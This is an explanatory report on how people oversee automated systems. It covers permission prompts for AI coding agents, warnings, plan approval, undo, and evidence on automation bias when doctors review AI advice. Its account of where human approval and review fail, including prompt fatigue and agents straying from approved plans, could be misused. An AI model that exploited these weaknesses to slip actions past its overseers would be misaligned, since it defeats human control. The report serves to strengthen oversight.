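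How often a warning is right probably affects whether people heed it. Nearly all the warnings about dangerous sites were true, whereas many identity warnings resulted from harmless faults in a site's setup. Repetition may also contribute. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the identity warning again on every visit. Chrome also displayed a full warning in some cases where Firefox just blocked the dangerous part of a page. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. They also found signs that technically skilled users ignored warnings more, so expertise doesn't guarantee that a developer will answer a prompt carefully.

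Refusing an agent's command is also more disruptive than turning back from a suspicious website, because it holds up the user's own work, whereas someone who leaves a website can often find the same thing elsewhere.

Browser research also suggests that Anthropic's experiment may exaggerate the problem. In ordinary use, only a third of people clicked through Firefox's identity warning, but 55% to 80% clicked through similar warnings in earlier laboratory studies. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. The warnings changed slightly after the laboratory studies, but people probably take more care with their own accounts and data.

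### Drug alerts that doctors override

Drug-safety alerts resemble an agent's permission prompts because they interrupt a professional who has already decided what to do. A doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact sees a warning and has to change the prescription or override the alert. In a 2020 review of 23 studies, Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46% and 96%. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Felisberto and colleagues estimated the rate for drug-interaction alerts at about 90%.

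Doctors are often right to override a drug interaction alert. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already be monitoring for the interaction. A 2018 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 73% of alerts for hospital inpatients. Reviewers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate and the rest inappropriate, which means that doctors wrongly dismissed nearly three in ten of all alerts. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides without separating appropriate ones from inappropriate ones could easily make treatment worse.

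In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same visit, and when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But they found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert, which doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people come to ignore any repeated prompt. The findings suggest that reducing clutter and repetition could keep clinicians attentive to a useful alert for a long time.

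### Deciding which actions need a prompt

A designer first has to decide whether to ask for confirmation. They can list the actions the machine may take and sort them by how hard they are to reverse and how much harm they could do.

| Kind of action | Example | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Editing a file whose earlier versions are saved | Act, and keep the earlier version |
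| Reversible for a short time | Sending an email | Wait briefly and offer "Undo" |
| Many small steps towards one result | Reorganising a shared folder | Present one plan for approval |
| Irreversible or costly | Deleting customer records | Ask, and show what will be lost |
| Rare and grave | Sending a missile alert to the public | Require typed details and, where time allows, a second person |
| Never justified | Placing an order above the desk's absolute limit | Refuse |

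Asking for approval less often can help users stop more dangerous requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a session, and its user stops 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 prompts and 5% of those after that, which are roughly the rates in Anthropic's experiment. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly across the session, the user stops 8% of them. Now suppose the agent asks only before irreversible actions, and that there are 40 of these, including 90% of the dangerous ones. If the user still stops 17% of the dangerous requests they see, they stop about 15% of all dangerous requests, nearly twice as many as before, while seeing a fifth as many prompts.

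No trial has shown that a real team would get this improvement. The example also assumes that the software sorts actions correctly, and an irreversible action that it wrongly treats as harmless goes ahead without a confirmation prompt. Even in the example, 85% of the dangerous requests still get through, so the remaining prompts also have to be better.

Anthropic applies a version of this principle. Its automatic check does not examine edits to files inside the user's project, because developers can review and reverse those through version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an agent may do alone, so that it interrupts people only for decisions that need their judgement. They also recommend enforced breaks in long sessions, but they did not test either proposal.

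Users will make their own exceptions to prompts, so the designer should offer narrow ones. "Always allow this program to run the project's tests" removes many needless prompts at little risk, but "Always allow this program" can remove the dangerous prompts too. An exception that expires when the task ends, like a shelved alarm in a control room, limits the damage from a hasty choice.

### Showing the consequence and favouring the safe answer

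A prompt that shows only a command leaves the person to work out what the command will do. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database. The prompt could show the line of code with the buttons "Yes" and "No". A better version would read: "Permanently delete the customer orders database? It contains 48,210 orders, and there is no backup." The buttons would be labeled "Keep database" and "Delete permanently".

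The prompt should get the number of orders and the fact that the backup is missing from the database system, not from the agent. If the software can't determine what the action will do, the prompt has to show that prominently. At Citigroup, the message about missing market data was one line among 711, and the trader could override it like any other. A missing total is a good reason to hold a trade until someone supplies the figure.

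There is little evidence that stating consequences more clearly leads to better decisions. The FCC recommended clearer wording after the Hawaii alert, but it based that judgement on one incident. The "Final Trade Confirmation" at Citigroup did show the consequence in dollars. In 2015, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that they had rewritten Chrome's identity warning to make it easier to understand, but that people understood it little better than before.

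The redesign did, however, change what people did. The new warning gave the safe choice a prominent button and moved the option to continue behind a less conspicuous link. In a field experiment, the share of people who turned back rose by more than 20 percentage points, which Felt and colleagues attributed to the visual emphasis on the safe choice. This is the best evidence for making the safe answer the default. It also shows the method's limit, because people who click the prominent button without understanding the warning will also click it when the warning is wrong.

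With a safe default, pressing Enter, closing the window or not responding never approves a dangerous action. Choosing the safe answer must also take little effort. At Citigroup, the only alternative to overriding the warnings was to cancel the entire basket. A third button, "Change the order", would have let the trader correct the entry without starting again and made it easier to stop and look.

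The safe default answer to a prompt depends on the situation. Delaying a deletion is nearly always safe, but a prompt that steers people away from sending a missile alert or starting an emergency shutdown could lead to deaths.

### Typed details for rare, grave actions

Someone who has to type something to confirm an action can't approve it by reflex, at least the first few times. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. In 2013, Jason Adelman and colleagues published a randomised trial with more than 4,000 clinicians. Some had to confirm the patient's identity with a click, and others by typing the patient's initials, sex and age. Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and typing reduced them by about 40%.

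The trial counted orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then entered for another patient. This method detects slips that were corrected quickly, but it misses errors that nobody noticed. Even with typing, more than half of the wrong-patient orders remained. Clinicians had to identify the patient in every order session, so the trial shows that typing can help with a frequent task. Applying the result to an action that someone takes once a year is an extrapolation.

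If a prompt always asks people to type "DELETE", they soon do it out of habit. Asking for a detail that changes each time, such as the name of the database, makes them look at the particular case. But if they can copy the detail from the prompt, the check is weak, because they can copy a number without thinking about whether it is right.

A confirmation prompt works better if it asks the person to type what they intend and the software compares the answer with the pending action. If the Citigroup software had hidden its total and asked the trader to type the intended value of the basket, the trader would presumably have entered $58 million. The software could then have compared this with $196 billion and stopped the order. This method catches slips because the person enters the intended value separately from the order. It would not have helped in Hawaii if the officer believed the attack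 was real, because the officer would have typed "real missile alert" and meant it.

A simpler alternative is to make people wait briefly before they can dismiss the prompt. In a 2015 study by Robert Green and colleagues, emergency departments used a prompt that showed the patient's identity and stayed on the screen for at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by about 30% at first and were still about 25% lower two years later. This suggests that habituation does not make every prompt ineffective within weeks, although the study compared periods before and after the change and had no randomised control group.

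Stronger obstacles can cause harm. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors responded as intended to 57% of these alerts, compared with about 14% in the control group. But the block delayed treatment for four patients, and the researchers ended the trial early. A hard limit suits a $444 billion order because no trader could have a legitimate reason to place one. Where legitimate exceptions exist, someone has to be able to authorise them quickly.

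### Approving a plan instead of every step

An agent that moves 60 files can ask for confirmation 60 times or present one plan, which lets the person judge the result as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues propose a related method in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together for review. This suits work that people can still reverse, but irreversible steps need a plan first.

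Grouping items into one prompt does little on its own to get people to read them. Citigroup's pop-up grouped 711 warnings into a list that hardly anyone would read. A useful plan opens with the overall effect and the exceptions, such as "Move 57 files to the archive and permanently delete 3." The person can then open the list and look at the three deletions.

The main evidence for asking users to approve plans is how often Claude Code's users rejected them, which doesn't show how often users catch dangerous steps. An agent can also depart from its plan, so the software has to compare each action with the approved version and ask again if, for example, the plan listed three files to delete and the agent tries to delete a fourth. Otherwise, one approval could cover everything the agent does afterward.

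### Why undo is often better than asking

An undo option lets people judge an action after they have seen its result, whereas a confirmation prompt requires them to imagine the result beforehand. Undo also avoids interrupting people in the many cases where the action was right. The interface designer Aza Raskin argued for it in a 2007 article, *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*, saying that people click through warnings by habit and realise their error a moment later. The wrong-patient trial is consistent with this account, since its measure depended on doctors noticing their own slips within ten minutes.

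Few studies directly compare undo with confirmation prompts in high-risk work, and designers often overestimate what they can undo. An agent can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't take back a confidential message that someone has read. Holding an email for 30 seconds works because the system hasn't sent it yet. When an action takes effect at once, the nearest substitute for undo is a correction that staff have written and tested beforehand. Hawaii had no such correction ready when it sent its false missile alert in 2018.

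An undo period is useful only if the person notices the error in time. At Citigroup, the trader had chosen an algorithm that divided the orders into small pieces and sold them over the day. Eleven minutes after the first pop-up, the trader looked at a separate system that measured the desk's exposure, saw a large and rapidly growing position in the wrong direction, and cancelled the orders. By then Citigroup had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm, partly because the algorithm sold slowly and partly because automatic controls had already suspended most of the orders.

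## Reviewing a machine's recommendation without simply agreeing

A person answering a confirmation prompt decides whether the machine may go ahead, while a person reviewing a recommendation has to judge whether the machine's answer to a difficult question is correct. For example, a radiologist examines a spot that software has marked on an X-ray, or a doctor reads a diagnosis that a language model has suggested. Many of these reviewers are experts with the evidence in front of them, yet they follow wrong advice surprisingly often. They also reject good advice, which can do as much harm.

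### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges for certain events. Some had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended responses, while the others had only the gauges. The researchers told participants that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

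When the aid did not flag an event, participants who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, participants followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them from healthcare. Using the few studies whose results could be combined, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This effect is much smaller than the one in the flight simulator, but it adds to the mistakes people make unaided.

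In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence and concluded that neither experience nor instructions prevent complacency and automation bias, both of which they traced to attention. Checking a reliable machine seldom reveals an error, so busy people turn their attention to other work. Experts are busy too, and telling them to check everything doesn't give them more attention.

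An experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh supports this account. Participants supervised an automated system while doing two other tasks. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. When supervising was their only task, they missed very few failures.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

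Recent trials have tested whether doctors resist bad recommendations better than students do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians judged why patients had respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI help. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

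In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted them. Doctors who could see the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average. Those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

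This understates the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because the other three cases were the same for both groups. If the whole difference came from the altered cases, the errors led to a drop of about 23 points in each of them.

Experience gives some protection against simply agreeing with a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays). The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of the 40 wrong.

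| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An automated system's failure to flag a problem can also mislead experts. In an experiment published in 2026, which Sánchez also discusses, ten British screening readers examined mammograms that included cancers the AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

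In an experiment published in 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether the doctors were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary willingness to take advice, from a person or a machine, when one is unsure.

In all these experiments, the system gave wrong advice far more often than one in clinical use should, and no patient could be harmed. The experiments show that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it harms patients.

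### How following advice hides the evidence against it

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers can learn from experience that a machine is unreliable. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, each of whom saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

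In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 100, the drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Physicians' rating of the drug | True effectiveness |
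|---|---|---|---|
| First, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, "barely sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, "barely sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The first experiment suggests that following advice can make its errors harder to notice. On average, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive", which left only three untreated patients for comparison. By following the label, physicians lost most of the information that could have shown it was wrong. Among the "barely sensitive" patients, they treated about 17 and left 13 untreated, and their average rating was almost exactly right.

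In the second experiment, physicians left about 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway. The physicians still rated the useless drug at 47, so a lack of untreated patients for comparison can't explain the rating. People commonly credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it, and the label added to that error.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been sensible at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and usually work with classifications that others have tested. But the physicians gave their ratings after 60 patients, when they had evidence of their own.

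### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If the machine's answer distorts the reviewer's judgement, one remedy is to ask for the judgement first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who chose which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut its carbohydrates. Some immediately saw a simulated AI's recommendation with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which required them to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or request it. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than with immediate explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited.

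In 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues also found that a wrong AI assessment did more damage when people saw it before giving their own judgement. But Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such benefit from judging first. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from what they believed was an AI system. Half classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their mind. The others saw the AI's answer first.

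The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy after every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, while those who judged first had a final accuracy of 52%, close to chance.

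Yet participants' unaided first judgements had not become less accurate. They judged better alone, then gave up some of those judgements for the machine's wrong answers. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

The remedy may have worked with meals and failed with heart sounds partly because the studies made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs and compared them with advice that came with explanations, while Schlicker and colleagues tested only the first judgement, against advice without a written explanation. With 24 people in each group, the later study could also have missed a modest benefit.

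The tasks also differed in how well people could defend their first answer. Someone who knows that rice contains more carbohydrate than chicken has a reason to disagree with a machine, while a doctor who thinks they heard a faint murmur has only an impression. Participants also rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling on average.

The participants had also read that the AI was 96% accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right in about six cases out of seven, so it is reasonable for the doctor to defer to it. The participants went wrong by continuing to believe the 96% figure when it no longer applied.

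First judgements can help to correct that mistake if software counts how often they differ from the AI's. In this example, the doctor and the AI should disagree on about 22 recordings in 100. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree on about 50. A doctor seeing one patient at a time easily misses such a change, but a running total would show it, regardless of who is right in each case.

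Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes extra time and can make reviewers stick to their first judgment. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague.

### Explanations help when they make checking easier

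Jabbour and colleagues found no clear evidence that showing reviewers a machine's reasons helps them spot the bad ones, as regulators and developers often hope it will. They gave half of their clinicians heat maps, coloured areas on the chest X-ray that marked what had influenced the model most. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were still 9.1 points less accurate than they had been unaided. Heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points compared with wrong advice alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

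Some of the heat maps should have been a strong warning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the model that relied on age highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs, where pneumonia does not occur. To use that clue, clinicians had to know what the colours represented and ask why a lung diagnosis depended on bones. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

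Other experiments have found little benefit from adding explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. AI suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding a simple explanation made no further difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image the AI had used, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

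Explanations can help people judge a machine's recommendation if checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. In medicine, a link to the laboratory result behind a suggested dose is similarly easy to check. A fluent paragraph about why a diagnosis is plausible doesn't help in this way, because checking it requires most of the reasoning the doctor hoped to avoid.

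### Stating confidence for the case at hand

The 96% figure in the heart-sound study was a general claim about the system. A signal is more useful if it shows the reviewer which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from other families supplied the ratings. These doctors scored an average of 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

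This result is encouraging because the signal takes only a moment to read. But the doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If several models learned the same misconception from similar data, they will all rate the error highly and the doctor will see a green light, which could be worse than seeing no light.

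### Accountability and training

In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors, but accountability for other parts of the task had no such effect. An employer who measures only how many cases a reviewer closes per hour therefore shouldn't expect careful checking.

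Being held accountable by others seems to help professionals less. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots who had been told they would have to account for their decisions made as many errors as other pilots. Pilots who privately felt more accountable checked more and missed less, but they may have been more careful pilots to begin with. Accountability can also make reviewers more likely to agree with a machine if they fear liability for overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right.

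Training has had mixed results. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations but did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error. Qazi and colleagues found that doctors remained vulnerable to automation bias after a 20-hour course. Sánchez points out that every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

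Letting people experience the machine's failures looks more promising than telling them about them. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw some wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could be wrong, but even they did not check everything they should have.

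### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People who review the recommendations of a reliable machine rarely see an error, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner and become more willing to dismiss a doubtful shape.

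Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer in a similar task in 2007, the effect largely disappeared. But it persists in harder searches. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

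The prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a better machine but doesn't cancel it. Suppose a reviewer misses errors at the rates from the baggage experiment. If the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer misses 16. If an improved machine makes 10 errors in 1,000, the reviewer misses 3. The machine's errors fall by a factor of ten, but the errors that get past the reviewer fall by a factor of only about five.

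Practice can counteract reviewers' reluctance to report rare targets. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report targets when they returned to images where targets were rare, but also increased their false alarms.

### Attention over long periods

The problem can get worse the longer someone watches. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by radar operators who missed signals late in a watch. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little further change. Half-hour breaks between half-hour watches prevented the decline. Uber's operator in Tempe had a similar task.

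Reviewing one recommendation after another is more active than watching a dial, so performance may decline less over time. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in English breast screening, where two readers examine each woman's images. In a trial of nearly 1.2 million women, published in 2016, some pairs of readers worked through a batch in opposite orders so that they would not both be tired for the same images. This did not increase the number of cancers they found, and readers did not detect fewer cancers towards the end of a batch. But the batches were fairly short, so the trial does not show that people can review all day without a break.

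### Does using the machine weaken the reviewer's own skill?

A reviewer who has lost the skill to do the task can't tell good advice from bad. The best-known evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI software that marks possible growths. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

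The AI may not have caused the fall of six percentage points within three months, though it would be alarming if it had. The researchers did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to nearly 1,400, so the doctors may simply have been busier. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), also advised caution about the result.

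Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of any type at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
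|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI and returned to about their original level without it, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly.

The Norwegian result weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish fall. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where a loss of vigilance might appear first. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured how they did without it, so they may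 have been relying on prompts that were absent rather than losing skill. Hospitals could distinguish these explanations by following doctors for longer after removing the AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Experiments with planted errors show what happens when the machine is wrong, while a trial in ordinary practice also counts the cases in which it is right. The largest such trial is the Swedish one reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one or two radiologists then read it, depending on the score, with the AI's marks to help them.

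| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez reports. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI group's gains came with many more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

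Radiologists were easily misled in the laboratory experiments but did well in this trial. The AI in the trial was probably right far more often than the suggestions in the experiments, so its good advice outweighed the bad. It also pointed to a particular place in the image, which a radiologist could check again in a few seconds. Sánchez suggests this ease of checking may be one reason AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. The risk scores may also have helped by concentrating the suspicious cases in a group that two people read, which should weaken the prevalence effect in that group.

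The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it does not establish that the radiologists caught the AI's errors. The AI group could have come out ahead even if radiologists accepted most of the machine's mistakes. Whether radiologists catch those mistakes matters little to a screening programme as long as the AI keeps working, but it would matter a great deal after a faulty update.

AI performance can shift when a system moves to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms. Alone, the system detected 54.1% of cancers over a long follow-up, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but it raised about 9 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and the images there differed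 enough from the earlier ones to require a new threshold.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers who distrust a machine disregard its correct answers. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, doctors and patients tend to tolerate errors less from AI than from human doctors, and trust that collapses after an error is hard to restore.

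Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. Access to the model may have helped the doctors so little because they dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or because they asked it poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

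Radiologists can give a machine's advice too little weight or too much. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists received an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. On average, they gave these estimates too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the estimates as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Dratsch's radiologists, who saw a finished rating instead of a probability, mostly deferred to it. The form of the advice may affect which error people make, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove it.

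Giving people some control over an algorithm's output seems to reduce their aversion to using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This approach suits forecasts, where a small adjustment does little damage, but a reviewer can't slightly adjust a yes-or-no decision such as whether to operate.

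### When the pair does better than either alone

A reviewer improves on the machine only by correcting more of its answers than they spoil. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *r* of its correct answers, then

accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If a machine is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but overturns 2% of its correct answers, the pair is slightly less accurate than the machine alone. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 15 of the 50 errors but spoils 19 of the 950 correct answers. As machines improve, the rate at which reviewers overturn correct answers matters more, because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix.

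The first block of the heart-sound study followed this pattern. The AI was right 90% of the time, and participants using its help were right 81% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad.

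Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined results from 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vinas and colleagues cite the analysis as evidence that the pair outperforms both, which is the opposite of its average result. The pair did tend to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Pairs did worse at choosing between options than at creating something, such as a text. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no clear difference.

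Most of those experiments used machines that are now several years old. Machines have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a reviewer today is more likely to lower the average by intervening. Reviewers can still be useful, though. If failing to stop a wrong operation does 50 times as much harm as delaying a right one, the 15 errors that the reviewer in the example fixes far outweigh the 19 answers they spoil.

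Human and machine judgments can also be combined without having a person review the machine's answer. In 2025, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and language models had given separately for more than 2,000 written medical cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of doctors or groups of models, largely because people and models made different mistakes. Since nobody saw anyone else's answer, automation bias could not occur. A hospital could use the same approach and send only the cases where the doctor and the model disagree to a second doctor, who would see a far higher share of difficult cases and have no single recommendation to agree with.

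Agarwal and colleagues similarly argued from their study of radiologists that, unless people learn to weigh the AI's estimates properly, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help. The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' judgement. A designer who wants a reviewer to add something should therefore first find out what information the reviewer can have that the machine lacks, and show it to them before the recommendation appears.

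## Measuring what the check catches, alone and with other safeguards

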